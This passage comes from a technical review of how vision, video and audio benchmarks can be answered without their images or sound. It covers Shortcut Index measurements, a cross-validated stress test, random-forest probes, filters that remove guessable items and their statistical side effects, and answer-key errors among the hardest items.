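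audio effect = ½ [(4 − 1) + (2 − (−3))] = 4

image effect = ½ [(4 − 2) + (1 − (−3))] = 3

The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the two, ignoring their signs:

Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|audio effect| + |image effect|) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

For a question about sound, the ideal value is 0. The surplus of "yes" answers in many MUSIC-AVQA templates does not distort these numbers, because a general preference for "yes" adds the same amount to all four margins and cancels out when they are subtracted.

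Swapping one input at a time would give an incomplete result. In the example, changing the image lowers the margin by 2 when a cello is playing and by 4 when none is. Ma and Lin measure this with an interaction term:

interaction = ½ (4 − 1 − 2 + (−3)) = −1

A value of zero would mean that the image has the same effect with either sound. Without all four cells, a tester would report either 2 or 4 as the effect of the image, depending on which sound was playing.

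Ma and Lin obtained the following averages for 65 questions about sound. They computed the index for each question before averaging, so the average index differs slightly from the ratio of the average effects.

| Model | Audio effect | Image effect | Shortcut Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| HumanOmniV2 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

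The image therefore affected answers to questions about sound roughly as much as the sound did. Two effects that were pure noise would also give an index of about one half on average, but the measured effects rule this out. When Ma and Lin randomly reassigned the clips to questions, both average effects centred on zero. On questions about the picture, where the ideal index is 1, the three models scored between 0.72 and 0.80.

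Ordinary accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA cannot reveal this reliance on the image, because the picture and sound of a real clip usually support the same answer. The reliance is a property of the models, not the test set, and training can reduce it. Ma and Lin trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni on swapped clips, always taking the correct answer from the input the question was about. On 128 new questions about sound, the model's index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. On the earlier 65 questions, with their clips unaltered, its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.3%.

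## Text-only models trained on a benchmark's own questions

Ma and Lin trained a model to rely less on the picture when a question was about sound. But training on questions like those in a benchmark may teach a model which answers are most often correct there, and its score will then rise even if it interprets images and sound no better than before.

### What an untrained model cannot know

A blind test measures what a model can work out from the wording and prior knowledge, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's other questions. On the skewed set of doors described earlier, a model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark has no basis for favoring "closed", so it scores about 50% without the photographs and the set looks sound. It could reach 80% only after reading a few dozen of the questions with their answers.

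The difference can be just as large in a real benchmark. Song and colleagues gave two strong models the questions and options of UCF101-AD, a video benchmark, without the videos, and the better one scored 1.8 points below chance. When they gave Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, each question together with the eight most similar questions from the benchmark and their answers, it scored 76.0 points above chance.

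The opposite happened on K9-Bench, another video benchmark, where the better untrained model scored 45.5 points above chance and the best attacker that could consult other items' answers scored only 18.5 above. That attacker probably relied on a weaker language model with less prior knowledge. A benchmark can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

### Training on four-fifths of the test

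Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a routine check, the Test-set Stress-Test, which they first posted in November 2025. It works as follows:

1. Discard the images or videos and keep the questions, options and recorded answers.
2. Divide the items into five parts, called folds.
3. Train a text-only language model on four of the folds.
4. Let it answer the items in the fifth fold.
5. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different fold held out, until every fold has had its turn.
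6. Subtract the score of the same model without any training.

With 1,000 items, each of the five trained models learns from 800 and answers the other 200. Every item gets one answer, from a model that did not train on it. Write f₀ for the untrained model and f₋ᵢ for the model trained without the fold that contains item i. The gain from training is then

gain = (1/n) Σ [c(f₋ᵢ, i) − c(f₀, i)]

where c is the credit a model earns on item i. This is 1 or 0 for multiple choice, and can be in between for a near miss on one of VSI-Bench's numerical questions.

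The text-only model is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues train it with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The revised version of their paper gives these gains:

| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all items | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 13.1 |
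| MMStar | 5.4 |
| MMMU | −0.7 |

The first version reported much larger gains, including 31.4 points for VSI-Bench, 33.3 for CV-Bench and 8.6 for MMMU. In both versions, the gains were far larger on the two spatial benchmarks than on MMMU, but the older figures overstate the problem.

Without visual input, a model that has not been trained on either benchmark's questions gets similar scores on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. After text-only training on those questions, its score rises more on VSI-Bench, whose questions come from a few templates. MMStar's questions vary more, so what the model learns from one helps less with the others.

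A benchmark can show a gain near zero and still be answerable without its images. GPT-4o's success on MMMU without images, described earlier, seems to come mainly from knowledge, which practice on other MMMU questions does not supply. The probe also had little training data, since MMMU's validation set has 900 items in 30 subjects, which leaves about 24 training questions per subject. The probe could easily miss a pattern confined to one subject, and Brown and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on what a model could exploit.

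The gain can also overstate the use of shortcuts, since a model may also learn to answer in the expected form. A model that starts out refusing, or replying in the wrong units, will score higher after training even on a test with no patterns. As a control for their own attackers, Song and colleagues shuffled the recorded answers among items with the same number of options, which keeps any surplus of one answer position but breaks the link between questions and answers. The attackers' remaining advantage was consistent with zero in 402 of 447 combinations of benchmark and attacker, and exceeded 5 points in 14. Training a language model on shuffled answers would similarly show how much of the gain on VSI-Bench comes from format.

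### What a random forest reveals

A trained language model's answers do not show which patterns it has learned. Brown and colleagues therefore built a second version of the test around a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items by a series of simple conditions, such as whether a question mentions a sofa. The forest needs only an ordinary processor, but someone has to design its inputs, called features.

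For questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, one feature counts how often each object held each position in the correct answers of the training folds. For questions about which object is nearest, another counts how often each option's object was the correct answer. Such features work for templated questions, but it is hard to write a program that extracts useful ones from a varied set like MMMU.

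The designer also has to keep the answers out of the features. One candidate feature for CV-Bench was how often the right answer to the held-out question had also been right for the same pair of objects in the training folds. Computing this count requires knowing the held-out answer, so Brown and colleagues exclude it from every forest score they report.

The clearest result is for VSI-Bench's questions about an object's longest dimension. The forest received the object's category and five statistics about that category from the training folds. It scored 61.4% on the benchmark's partial-credit scale, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. The average logarithm of the category's sizes had an importance of 0.968, meaning that it accounted for 96.8% of the total improvement the trees got from their conditions.

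The random forest was thus recalling the typical size of each kind of object. A benchmark builder could remove this shortcut by dropping categories whose sizes barely vary, such as dishwashers, or by choosing examples of more varied sizes. However, the feature importances describe only how the forest reached its answers, and a vision-language model with the same score might have used a different method.

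Both versions of the test also score each item by the model's confidence in the right answer when that item is held out. These scores depend heavily on the probe. Brown and colleagues used them to choose VSI-Bench questions for removal, selecting 200 with the language model and 1,000 with the forest. The two lists had 68 questions in common, compared with about 40 expected for two random lists of those lengths.

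Part of the disagreement may arise because the language model's list ranked questions by how much training raised the model's confidence, while the forest's list ranked them by final confidence. The language model's list included only 0.4% of the object-size questions, compared with 31.2% for the forest's, perhaps because the language model could already estimate the size of a dishwasher and training added little. The choice of language model also affects the ranking. When LLaMA-3-8B replaced Qwen2-7B, the rank correlation between the two sets of item scores was 0.58, and about 60% of the 1,000 most suspect questions were the same. The test is better at detecting that a benchmark has a problem than at identifying which questions cause it.

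### Answers that no evaluated model sees

An obvious objection is that the probe trains on the test's answers, which an honestly evaluated model has never seen. A large gain by the probe might therefore have no bearing on that model's score.

Brown and colleagues reply that they are auditing the test, not the models. The probe never trains on the item it is answering, so it cannot memorise that item's answer and has to use regularities shared across items. Developers also tune their models and training data to any benchmark that becomes a standard, so the paper warns that "if a benchmark can be gamed, it will be". Training the probe on separate practice questions would be a fairer imitation of what developers do, but it could miss quirks of the particular test, such as those introduced by sampling or human review.

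Holding out a question may not prevent leakage if other questions describe the same scene. VSI-Bench asks many questions about each room. Suppose a training question reveals that the sofa is the object closest to the television. The probe might then use that fact to answer a held-out question about the same sofa, if the combination of objects mentioned identifies the room. An evaluated model without the answer key could not do this.

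Song and colleagues' audit suggests that such leaks can be large. On Video-TT, the better of their two untrained models scored 3.3 points above chance without the videos, while an attacker that received the answers to other questions about the same video scored 73.2. Across the audit, the median advantage of this kind of attacker rose from 8.8 points on samples of 300 items to 18.5 on the full benchmarks, which contain more questions about each video. The attacker that looked up similar questions hardly improved, from 14.9 to 15.7.

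Brown and colleagues repeated their VSI-Bench test with all the questions about a scene in the same fold, so that no model was tested on a scene it had trained on. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so almost all of it comes from patterns that hold across rooms. The random forest's score fell more, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 34.0%, so the forest lost nearly half of its lead over that rule. The forest's features count particular pairs of objects, and the same pairs probably recur in questions about the same room.

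These results resolve the objection for the test set, but they don't show whether models learn the same patterns during normal training, without access to any of the benchmark's answers.

### The same patterns in ordinary training

Brown and colleagues checked this with 10,000 new questions, generated by the same procedure as VSI-Bench from the training portions of the datasets that supply its videos. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on these questions and tested it on the original benchmark. For comparison, the table also includes two other models, tested without further training.

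| Model | With video | Without video | Input gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 | 32.5 | 12.8 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 19.2 |

Training raised LLaVA-Video's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The input gain therefore grew by only 1.6 points, so the 20.4-point rise is weak evidence that the model became much better at understanding space. After training, the model scored higher without the video than it had with the video before training, and almost as high as the much larger InternVL2.5-26B scored with the video.

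However, without the video, the untrained model scored 8.1 points lower than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Learning which answers are common, or even just which range of numbers is sensible, could account for 8.1 points of its 18.8-point gain. To gain the other 10.7 points, the model had to connect particular questions with particular answers.

Like any high blind score, these results don't prove that the trained model ignores the video. In the table, Cambrian-S has both the highest score without the video and the largest input gain, so a model can learn a benchmark's patterns and also make good use of its videos. A developer can't tell from the total score which of the two a round of training has improved.

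### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

The most extreme case comes from medicine. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, some of which are probably more than a hundred times its size, and it beat the radiologists by over 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

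The radiologists in the study by Pal and colleagues were three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases. The best scored 77.27%. The result shows that a model can score above the average resident on this test without looking at an X-ray. It is not evidence that a language model knows more about chest X-rays than a doctor, because the residents, unlike the model, had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, and the small sample gives each of their scores a margin of error of about six points.

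This result undermines a comparison in the original paper. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, scored 83.84% on the same cases with the X-rays, and Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert human performance. MedGemma may well have read the X-rays correctly, but outscoring the residents is weak evidence of that, because a small text-only model can do it too.

The patterns probably come from how the questions were written. Pal and colleagues had GPT-4o, without seeing the X-ray, turn each radiologist's report into a question, a correct answer and three wrong ones. As in MedMosaic, the model may have worded the correct answers differently from the wrong ones. More than a third of the questions are also about absent findings, and radiologists routinely note the absence of the same few conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, so these may be the correct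 answer unusually often.

Pal and colleagues had radiologists review samples of the questions and removed questions that were too similar to one another. Neither step would catch such a pattern, because each question can be reasonable by itself and only someone who has read thousands of them would see the pattern. The text-only model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so reading its reasoning would not have exposed it either.

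Asadi and colleagues attribute the model's success to hidden cues in the wording and structure of the benchmark. Some of it could also come from medical knowledge that Qwen2.5-3B already had. Subtracting the model's score before training from its score after training, as in the Test-set Stress-Test, would separate the two.

### Audio training that helps without the audio

Audio-language models also improve on benchmarks for reasons unrelated to how well they process sound. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) trained two of these models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. For training, they used AVQA questions with audio, the same questions without audio, or written science questions from the easier part of ARC. They then tested each model on MMAU's 1,000-item split.

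| Model | Training | With audio | Without audio | Input gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | none | 52.7 | 30.5 | 22.2 |
| | AVQA with sound | 63.2 | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| | AVQA, text only | 58.8 | 42.4 | 16.4 |
| | science, text only | 60.2 | 42.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | none | 65.9 | 49.3 | 16.6 |
| | AVQA with sound | 68.6 | 51.7 | 16.9 |
| | AVQA, text only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 16.4 |
| | science, text only | 68.2 | 51.7 | 16.5 |

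Training on AVQA with the sound raised Qwen2-Audio's MMAU score by 10.5 points when tested with the recordings and by 14.1 without them. Its input gain, the score with audio minus the score without it, therefore fell by 3.6 points. Qwen2.5-Omni improved by only 2.7 points with audio and 2.4 without, and these changes are within the sampling error of a 1,000-item test.

The science questions are a different case from VSI-Bench and ReXVQA. They contain no sound and are unrelated to MMAU, so they can't have taught a model which answers are more often correct on MMAU. Yet training on them raised Qwen2-Audio's score with audio by 7.5 points. Rouditchenko and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improves a model's reasoning about text. The model may instead have formatted its answers better, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same model, which also wouldn't involve better listening.

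When tested with the recordings, Qwen2-Audio scored 4.4 points higher after training on AVQA with the sound than after training on only the text of the same questions. Perhaps four points of its 10.5-point gain came from the sound in the training examples.

Training only on questions that need the audio may not solve the problem. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) identifies such questions by comparing a model's answers when it is given the real recording and when it is given 30 seconds of silence. The developers of AudioMCQ trained their model on questions filtered for strong reliance on the recording. When Chen and colleagues tested it on MMAU, it had gained 5.0 points with the real audio and 6.4 with silence.

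The difference between those two gains is too small to show that the model had become worse at using the audio. But it evidently got better at answering without the audio despite the filter. A question that one model cannot answer from the text alone may still share a pattern with thousands of others, and another model trained on all of them together may learn that pattern.

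## Benchmarks with guessable items removed

A benchmark builder can filter a test by giving models every item without its image or sound (a partial-input probe) and removing the items they answer correctly. Filters differ mainly in which models they use and how many of those models must answer an item correctly before the builder removes it.

A lower blind score after filtering is poor evidence that the filter worked. If the same model is used for filtering and for the new test, its blind score drops towards zero whether or not the text gave anything away, because the filter removed every item the model answered correctly without the image or audio, including lucky guesses. A fairer check uses a model that took no part in the filtering and compares the filtered test with a random-removal control, a copy of the original test with the same number of items deleted at random. Random deletion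 leaves the full score, the blind score and the input gain unchanged on average, so a clear difference between the filtered test and the control must come from the choice of items.

### Two filters from 2024

According to Brown and colleagues, MMStar's builders excluded candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then chose the final set by hand. MMMU-Pro's builders started by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer.

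MMStar's items are fairly hard to answer without the images, at least for small models. The text-only Qwen2-7B scores 24.2%, about the chance level, and the 2026 audit found only slightly more items on which the image made no difference than coincidence predicts. Asadi and colleagues report that a stronger model, GPT-5.1, correctly answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 four-option items without the images, while random guessing would get about 433. If a model guessed at random on the items it couldn't otherwise answer, it would have to answer about 530 without guessing to reach 829.

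GPT-5.1 can probably recall facts that the models used for filtering in 2024 could not. The questions are public, so its training data may also have included them. A count of correct answers doesn't distinguish broader knowledge from earlier exposure to the questions.

### Pruning in rounds

Brown and colleagues filter with a probe that has trained on the benchmark's own questions. Their iterative bias pruning works as follows:

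1. Score each remaining question by how well the probe answers it when that question is held out.
2. Stop if no score exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, delete a batch of the highest-scoring questions.
4. Retrain the probe on what is left and start again, until the deletions reach a set limit.

Retraining matters because every deletion changes which answers are common. Suppose 55 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2", 25 have the answer "3", and the other 20 have various answers. Deleting all the "2"s in a single pass leaves 45 questions, 56% of which have the answer "3", so "3" becomes about as common as "2" was. Deleting 30 of the "2"s would leave both answers at 36%. The loop comes from AFLite, an earlier algorithm for text datasets, which also used random subsets of the same size as a control.

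Brown and colleagues made the released set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with a hand-written filter for each question type instead of this loop. The filters used answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category, and removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54%. The researchers mainly tested the version of LLaVA-Video-7B that had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Its blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its full score from 57.1% to 48.7%. The table compares this model's input gain after different kinds of removal.

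| Method of removal | Questions kept | Input gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random | about 2,360 | 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning, same fraction of every question type | 2,360 | 14.1 |
| Automatic pruning, same numbers per type as the hand-written filters | 2,362 | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |

Ten random removals varied with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so the 16.7 is not a result of shrinking the test. It could partly result from a different mix of questions. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, which changed the shares considerably:

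| Question type | Share of VSI-Bench | Share of VSI-Bench-Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, easy | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Relative direction, medium | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Relative direction, hard | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Object size | 18.6% | 14.9% |
| Room size | 5.6% | 8.5% |

Automatic pruning that removed the same fraction of every question type kept the mix unchanged and still widened the gain to 14.1, so at least some of the effect comes from which questions it removed within each type. Weighting the types by their old shares would restore the mix in the overall score, but not the lost precision. Only 54 medium direction questions remain, so a score on them has a margin of error of about 13 points. Brown and colleagues present the set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

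Filtering changed the gain by more than a point for only three of the seven models compared. One of them, Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, went from a gain of 19.2 points to 26.0. The two largest changes were in the two models with the highest blind scores on the original set, as one would expect if the deleted questions mostly rewarded models that had already learned the patterns. The ranking also changed. On the original questions, InternVL3-9B scored 43.6%, behind InternVL2.5-26B (45.3%) and InternVL2.5-8B (44.0%). On the filtered questions, it scored 41.5%, ahead of both (38.4% and 37.5%). Either the removal of shortcuts or the new mix of questions could be responsible, and scores by question type would help show which.

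A probe's results can also suggest progress that a vision-language model's results do not confirm. In another run, automatic pruning removed 1,000 questions regardless of type. The random forest used as the probe became less and less accurate on the remaining questions, but LLaVA-Video's input gain stayed at 12.4.

Models can still learn patterns in VSI-Bench-Debiased that raise their scores without the video. Training on the 10,000 similar questions raised LLaVA-Video's score by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not need the video. On the original set, the share was more than nine-tenths. Repeating the stress test on the filtered questions would have shown whether the deletions had created new surpluses, but Brown and colleagues did not do this.

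On MMMU, where the probe had learned almost nothing from training on the text, pruning did no better than deleting questions at random. Deleting the 100 most suspect questions raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's input gain from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Across 1,000 random deletions of the same size, the gain ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

### How many items luck deletes

Asadi and colleagues propose a blunter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a fixed group of models. Every model in the group answers the whole benchmark without images, and the filter deletes every item that at least one of them gets right. Their group was GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. An optional extra step, which they left out of the reported results, would also delete whatever a text-only model can answer after training on the deleted items. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the share of items the filter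 would delete if three models guessed at random.

| Benchmark | Options | Items | Items kept | Deleted | Deleted by guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 58% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 49% |

The filter would delete 58% of a four-option test even if the text contained no clues, according to the formula for repeated guesses. Asadi and colleagues warn that a high deletion rate does not necessarily mean a benchmark is bad, but they attribute the rate to leaked data and hidden patterns and do not mention lucky guesses.

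On MicroVQA, the three models also succeeded on largely different items. If their blind successes had been independent, the filter would have removed 79% of the items, close to the actual 77%. Adding a fourth model to the filter would therefore probably remove many more.

Song and colleagues met the same problem on a larger scale when they assembled Video-Index, a set of 840 questions from a pool of 505,518. They screened each question with five attempts by two small models. Qwen3-VL-8B tried it from the text, from the options alone and from a single frame, and Qwen3-VL-2B tried it from 32 frames in order and again from shuffled frames. They deleted the question if any attempt succeeded. This removed 76% of the distinct questions, the same share that five independent random guesses would remove if every question had four options. The deletion rate is therefore weak evidence of how many questions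 contained shortcuts, although the exact match is a coincidence, because the number of options varies and models tend to repeat their guesses.

One of the five attempts gives Qwen3-VL-2B the frames in order, which is the normal task rather than a test for shortcuts. This step therefore deletes questions that a small model can answer by watching the video, so the remaining set is harder as well as less guessable.

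Benchmark builders could reduce the role of luck by testing each model three times with the options shuffled and deleting an item only if a model answers it correctly every time. A model that guesses at random each time would get all three right on 1.6% of four-option items, and three such models together would delete under 5%. However, the filter would keep some items that a model can usually answer without the image or audio.

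### Survivors whose wording points the wrong way

A filter that removes every item where the text led some model to the right answer keeps the items where the text led all of them to a wrong one. The B-Clean scores, all with images, suggest how much this matters:

| Benchmark | Model | All items | Surviving items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 68.2 |
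| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 23.2 |

On the 240 MicroVQA items left after filtering, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It got 37 right, whereas random guessing would average 48 and do that badly only about one time in twenty. Failing to read the images would by itself only lower a model's score to chance. More likely, the model's text prior leads it to a plausible wrong option even when it has the image, or the recorded answer is wrong and a correct reply is marked wrong. The filter tends to keep both kinds of item because models tested without the image rarely get them right.

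The filter also removed good evidence that models use the images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA items correctly with the images and 456 without them, so there must be at least 185 items that it answered correctly only with the images. Only 37 of those items stayed in the benchmark. The filter removed the other 148 or more because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the images, perhaps by luck.

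Asadi and colleagues report that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout. After filtering, the two models that swapped are 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five items) and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten). Each score has a margin of error of roughly four points, so these are ties. GPT-5.1 led by eight points on MMMU-Pro before filtering, and the loss of that lead is probably too large a change to be noise. But because of how the remaining items were selected, the change may reflect which model is more easily misled by the wording.

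Video-Index shows the same effect more strongly. After the screening, Song and colleagues ranked the remaining questions by how badly the attackers had done on them. Claude Opus 5 checked the recorded answers of the 3,000 hardest against the video frames, and the final set contains 210 questions from each of four skill groups, with no video used twice. Some results were:

| Model | With video | Text only |
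|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 21.3 |
| Human volunteers | 55.0 | 17.5 |

The nine open models in the study scored between 1.4% and 7.5% from the text alone. Guessing would give 25% on four-option questions and 10% even with ten options, so the wording must lead these models to wrong answers. Qwen3-VL-8B has the lowest text-only score because it did much of the filtering. That probably also lowers its score with the video, since the filtering removed every question it could answer from a single frame.

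The scores of Claude and the volunteers show that many of the questions are answerable. The open models' scores with video, 9.4% to 19.0%, understate how well they understand video in general, because the question selection worked against models like them. Claude may have a small advantage. If it rejected questions whose recorded answers conflicted with its own reading of the frames, the test would exclude some questions it would have got wrong.

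### Filters for sound

Zang and colleagues repaired MuChoMusic without deleting anything. Their method, RUListening, keeps each music question and its correct answer and replaces the wrong options. It scores a set of options with the Perceptual Index, which is the share of a text-only model's probability that goes to the wrong ones:

PI = p(wrong options | question) / p(all options | question)

If the model assigns 60% probability to the correct answer and 40% to the three wrong options combined, the index is 0.4. If it spreads its probability evenly over the four options, the index is 0.75.

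To raise the index, Zang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write many plausible wrong answers from a description of the recording. They then had a smaller text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, choose between the correct answer and three of these at a time, and kept the wrong answer it rated most likely. They repeated this until they had four wrong answers. In the finished test, a model answers each question four times, with a different wrong answer left out each time.

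The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861. The paper also gives an average increase per question of 0.338, which doesn't match these figures. The 11 text-only models fell to about chance, although only one of them had been used to help choose the options. When Zang and colleagues replaced the music with noise, the audio-language models also fell to chance or below. OpenMU had scored lower than the text-only model it was built from, but it now ranks fourth of 15 models, while that text-only model ranks twelfth.

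But 0.861 is higher than an even spread would give. The text-only model now puts about 14% of its probability on the correct answer, less than an even share, so the option it rates most likely is wrong more often than it would be by chance. A model that learned to avoid that option could beat chance without using the audio.

Replacing the answer options preserves the mix of questions, including the faulty ones. Two questions have "Not specified in the description" as the "correct" answer, although the person or model taking the test never sees a description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 201 of the 1,187 questions as problematic, some of them mistakenly.

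Deletion is the main tool in the 2026 edition of DCASE, a yearly research challenge on the analysis of sound. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, describe four filters:

1. Several audio-language models answer with silence in place of the recording. If more than one is right, the item goes.
2. A model computes the perplexity of each option, a measure of how unexpected the text is, again with silence. If the correct option is the least unexpected, the item goes.
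3. A text-only model answers from the question and options. If it is right, the item goes.
4. People check twice that the recorded answer fits the audio and that each wrong option is plausible but does not fit.

Requiring two successes at the first step protects some items from lucky guesses. The second and third steps lack this protection, and together they would delete 44% of four-option items that contained no clue. The second step also creates a clue, because the most expected option is always wrong in the items that pass it. Anyone who ran the same model could rule that option out and guess among the other three, which raises the chance level from 25% to 33%.

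The final evaluation set has 3,000 items. Fourteen teams entered 36 systems, all based on open models. The systems scored between 31.87% and 58.33%, with a median of 50.87%. The winning entry, from Chung-Ang University, combined two audio-language models. The same team scored 57.30% with a single model of 8 billion parameters, and He and colleagues advise treating differences of about a point as ties. Their summary doesn't include the 36 systems' scores with the audio replaced by silence, so it doesn't show how much of the top score of 58.33% depends on the audio.

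Two test sets can pass the same filters and still differ in difficulty. The organisers put the 1,607 development items, which teams could use while building their systems, through the same four steps. The 30 systems with comparable results scored an average of 11.9 points higher on the development items than on the evaluation set, which the organisers had deliberately made harder. The two teams whose scores dropped most, by about 25 points, had tuned their systems using the development items.

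### Wrong answer keys among the hardest items

All 36 systems missed the same 233 items (7.8%) in the DCASE test. He and colleagues attribute these failures to weaknesses that current models share and call for better audio encoders. They may be right, but there are two other possible explanations.

One possibility is bad luck. Thirty-six independent guessers would almost never all miss the same four-option item. But the 36 systems use only six base models, and six independent guessers would all miss 18% of the items they had to guess. The other possibility is that some recorded answers are wrong. The human check should have caught most of these, but filtering concentrates the ones the check missed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have wrong answers, and a filter deletes 80% of the sound items but only 30% of the faulty ones, because blind models rarely choose the wrong answer that was recorded.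 The filter keeps 194 sound items and 21 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to about 10%.

The DatologyAI team looked for such items when it built DatBench, the cleaned-up image collection presented in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*. Besides applying the blind filter described earlier, the team flagged every item that all 27 of its models got wrong. GPT-5.2 then examined each flagged item along with its recorded answer. The team removed the items that GPT-5.2 judged ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too blurred to answer, and kept the rest as valid hard cases.

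| Dataset | Items | Missed by all 27 models | Removed as defective | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |
| ChartQA Pro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 342 | 131 | 4.2% |
| TallyQA (counting) | 38,589 | 798 | 487 | 1.3% |
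| VQA v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline claim is that up to 42% of the items in some datasets are mislabelled or ambiguous, but 42% is the average across three spatial datasets. The worst single dataset loses half its items.

These judgements come from one model, GPT-5.2, and the DatologyAI team accepts that it may sometimes mistake specialised but valid reasoning for a defect. The MMMU-Pro figure also needs care because the team had turned many multiple-choice questions into open ones before testing, apparently including these, and a question can become ambiguous without its options. In the four-option version, Gemini-3-Pro agreed with the key on 72.8% of the B-Clean survivors. Most of the recorded answers there must therefore be sound, but the same cannot be concluded for MicroVQA's survivors.

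Removing items that every model fails takes away no correct answers, so it multiplies every score on that dataset by 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of items removed. In the driving set, a score of 20% becomes 36%. The order of the 27 models cannot change, because the removed items did not distinguish between them.

This arithmetic casts doubt on the DatBench team's explanation that counting scores rose because it removed items with wrong labels. Only 1.3% of the counting items were removed for that reason, which would by itself raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 80.4% to about 81.4%. After both the blind filter and the label check, the model's score fell to 76.5%. It reached 92.4% only on the smaller final selection.

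That selection uses a third filter. For each item, the team computed the correlation between answering it correctly and a model's overall ability, and preferred items that strong models solve and weak ones miss. This makes small differences between models easier to see. The models' scores ranged from 65% to 80% on general questions and from 10% to 65% on DatBench. An item that every model fails has no such correlation, so the team added back some of the verified hard cases, up to a fifth of each set. The scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of the share of ordinary questions a model can answer.

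### Why filtered tests expire

The questions each filter selects depend on the models used to run it. Brown and colleagues' language model and random forest selected largely different questions from the same benchmark, and the DatologyAI team expects its most informative questions to change for models above 10 billion parameters. A filter built with weak models leaves in questions that stronger models can answer without the image, as happened with MMMU-Pro.

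Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores hold only within the group of models used for filtering. A new model would have an unfair advantage because the filter removed items that the three original models answered by luck or from memory, but kept others that the new model could answer the same way. Filtering again with the new model included would make the comparison fair but remove more items. Even a model that learned nothing from the text would guess about a quarter of the remaining four-option items correctly, and those items would be removed. After ten such models were added, MMMU-Pro's 428 remaining items would fall to about 24.

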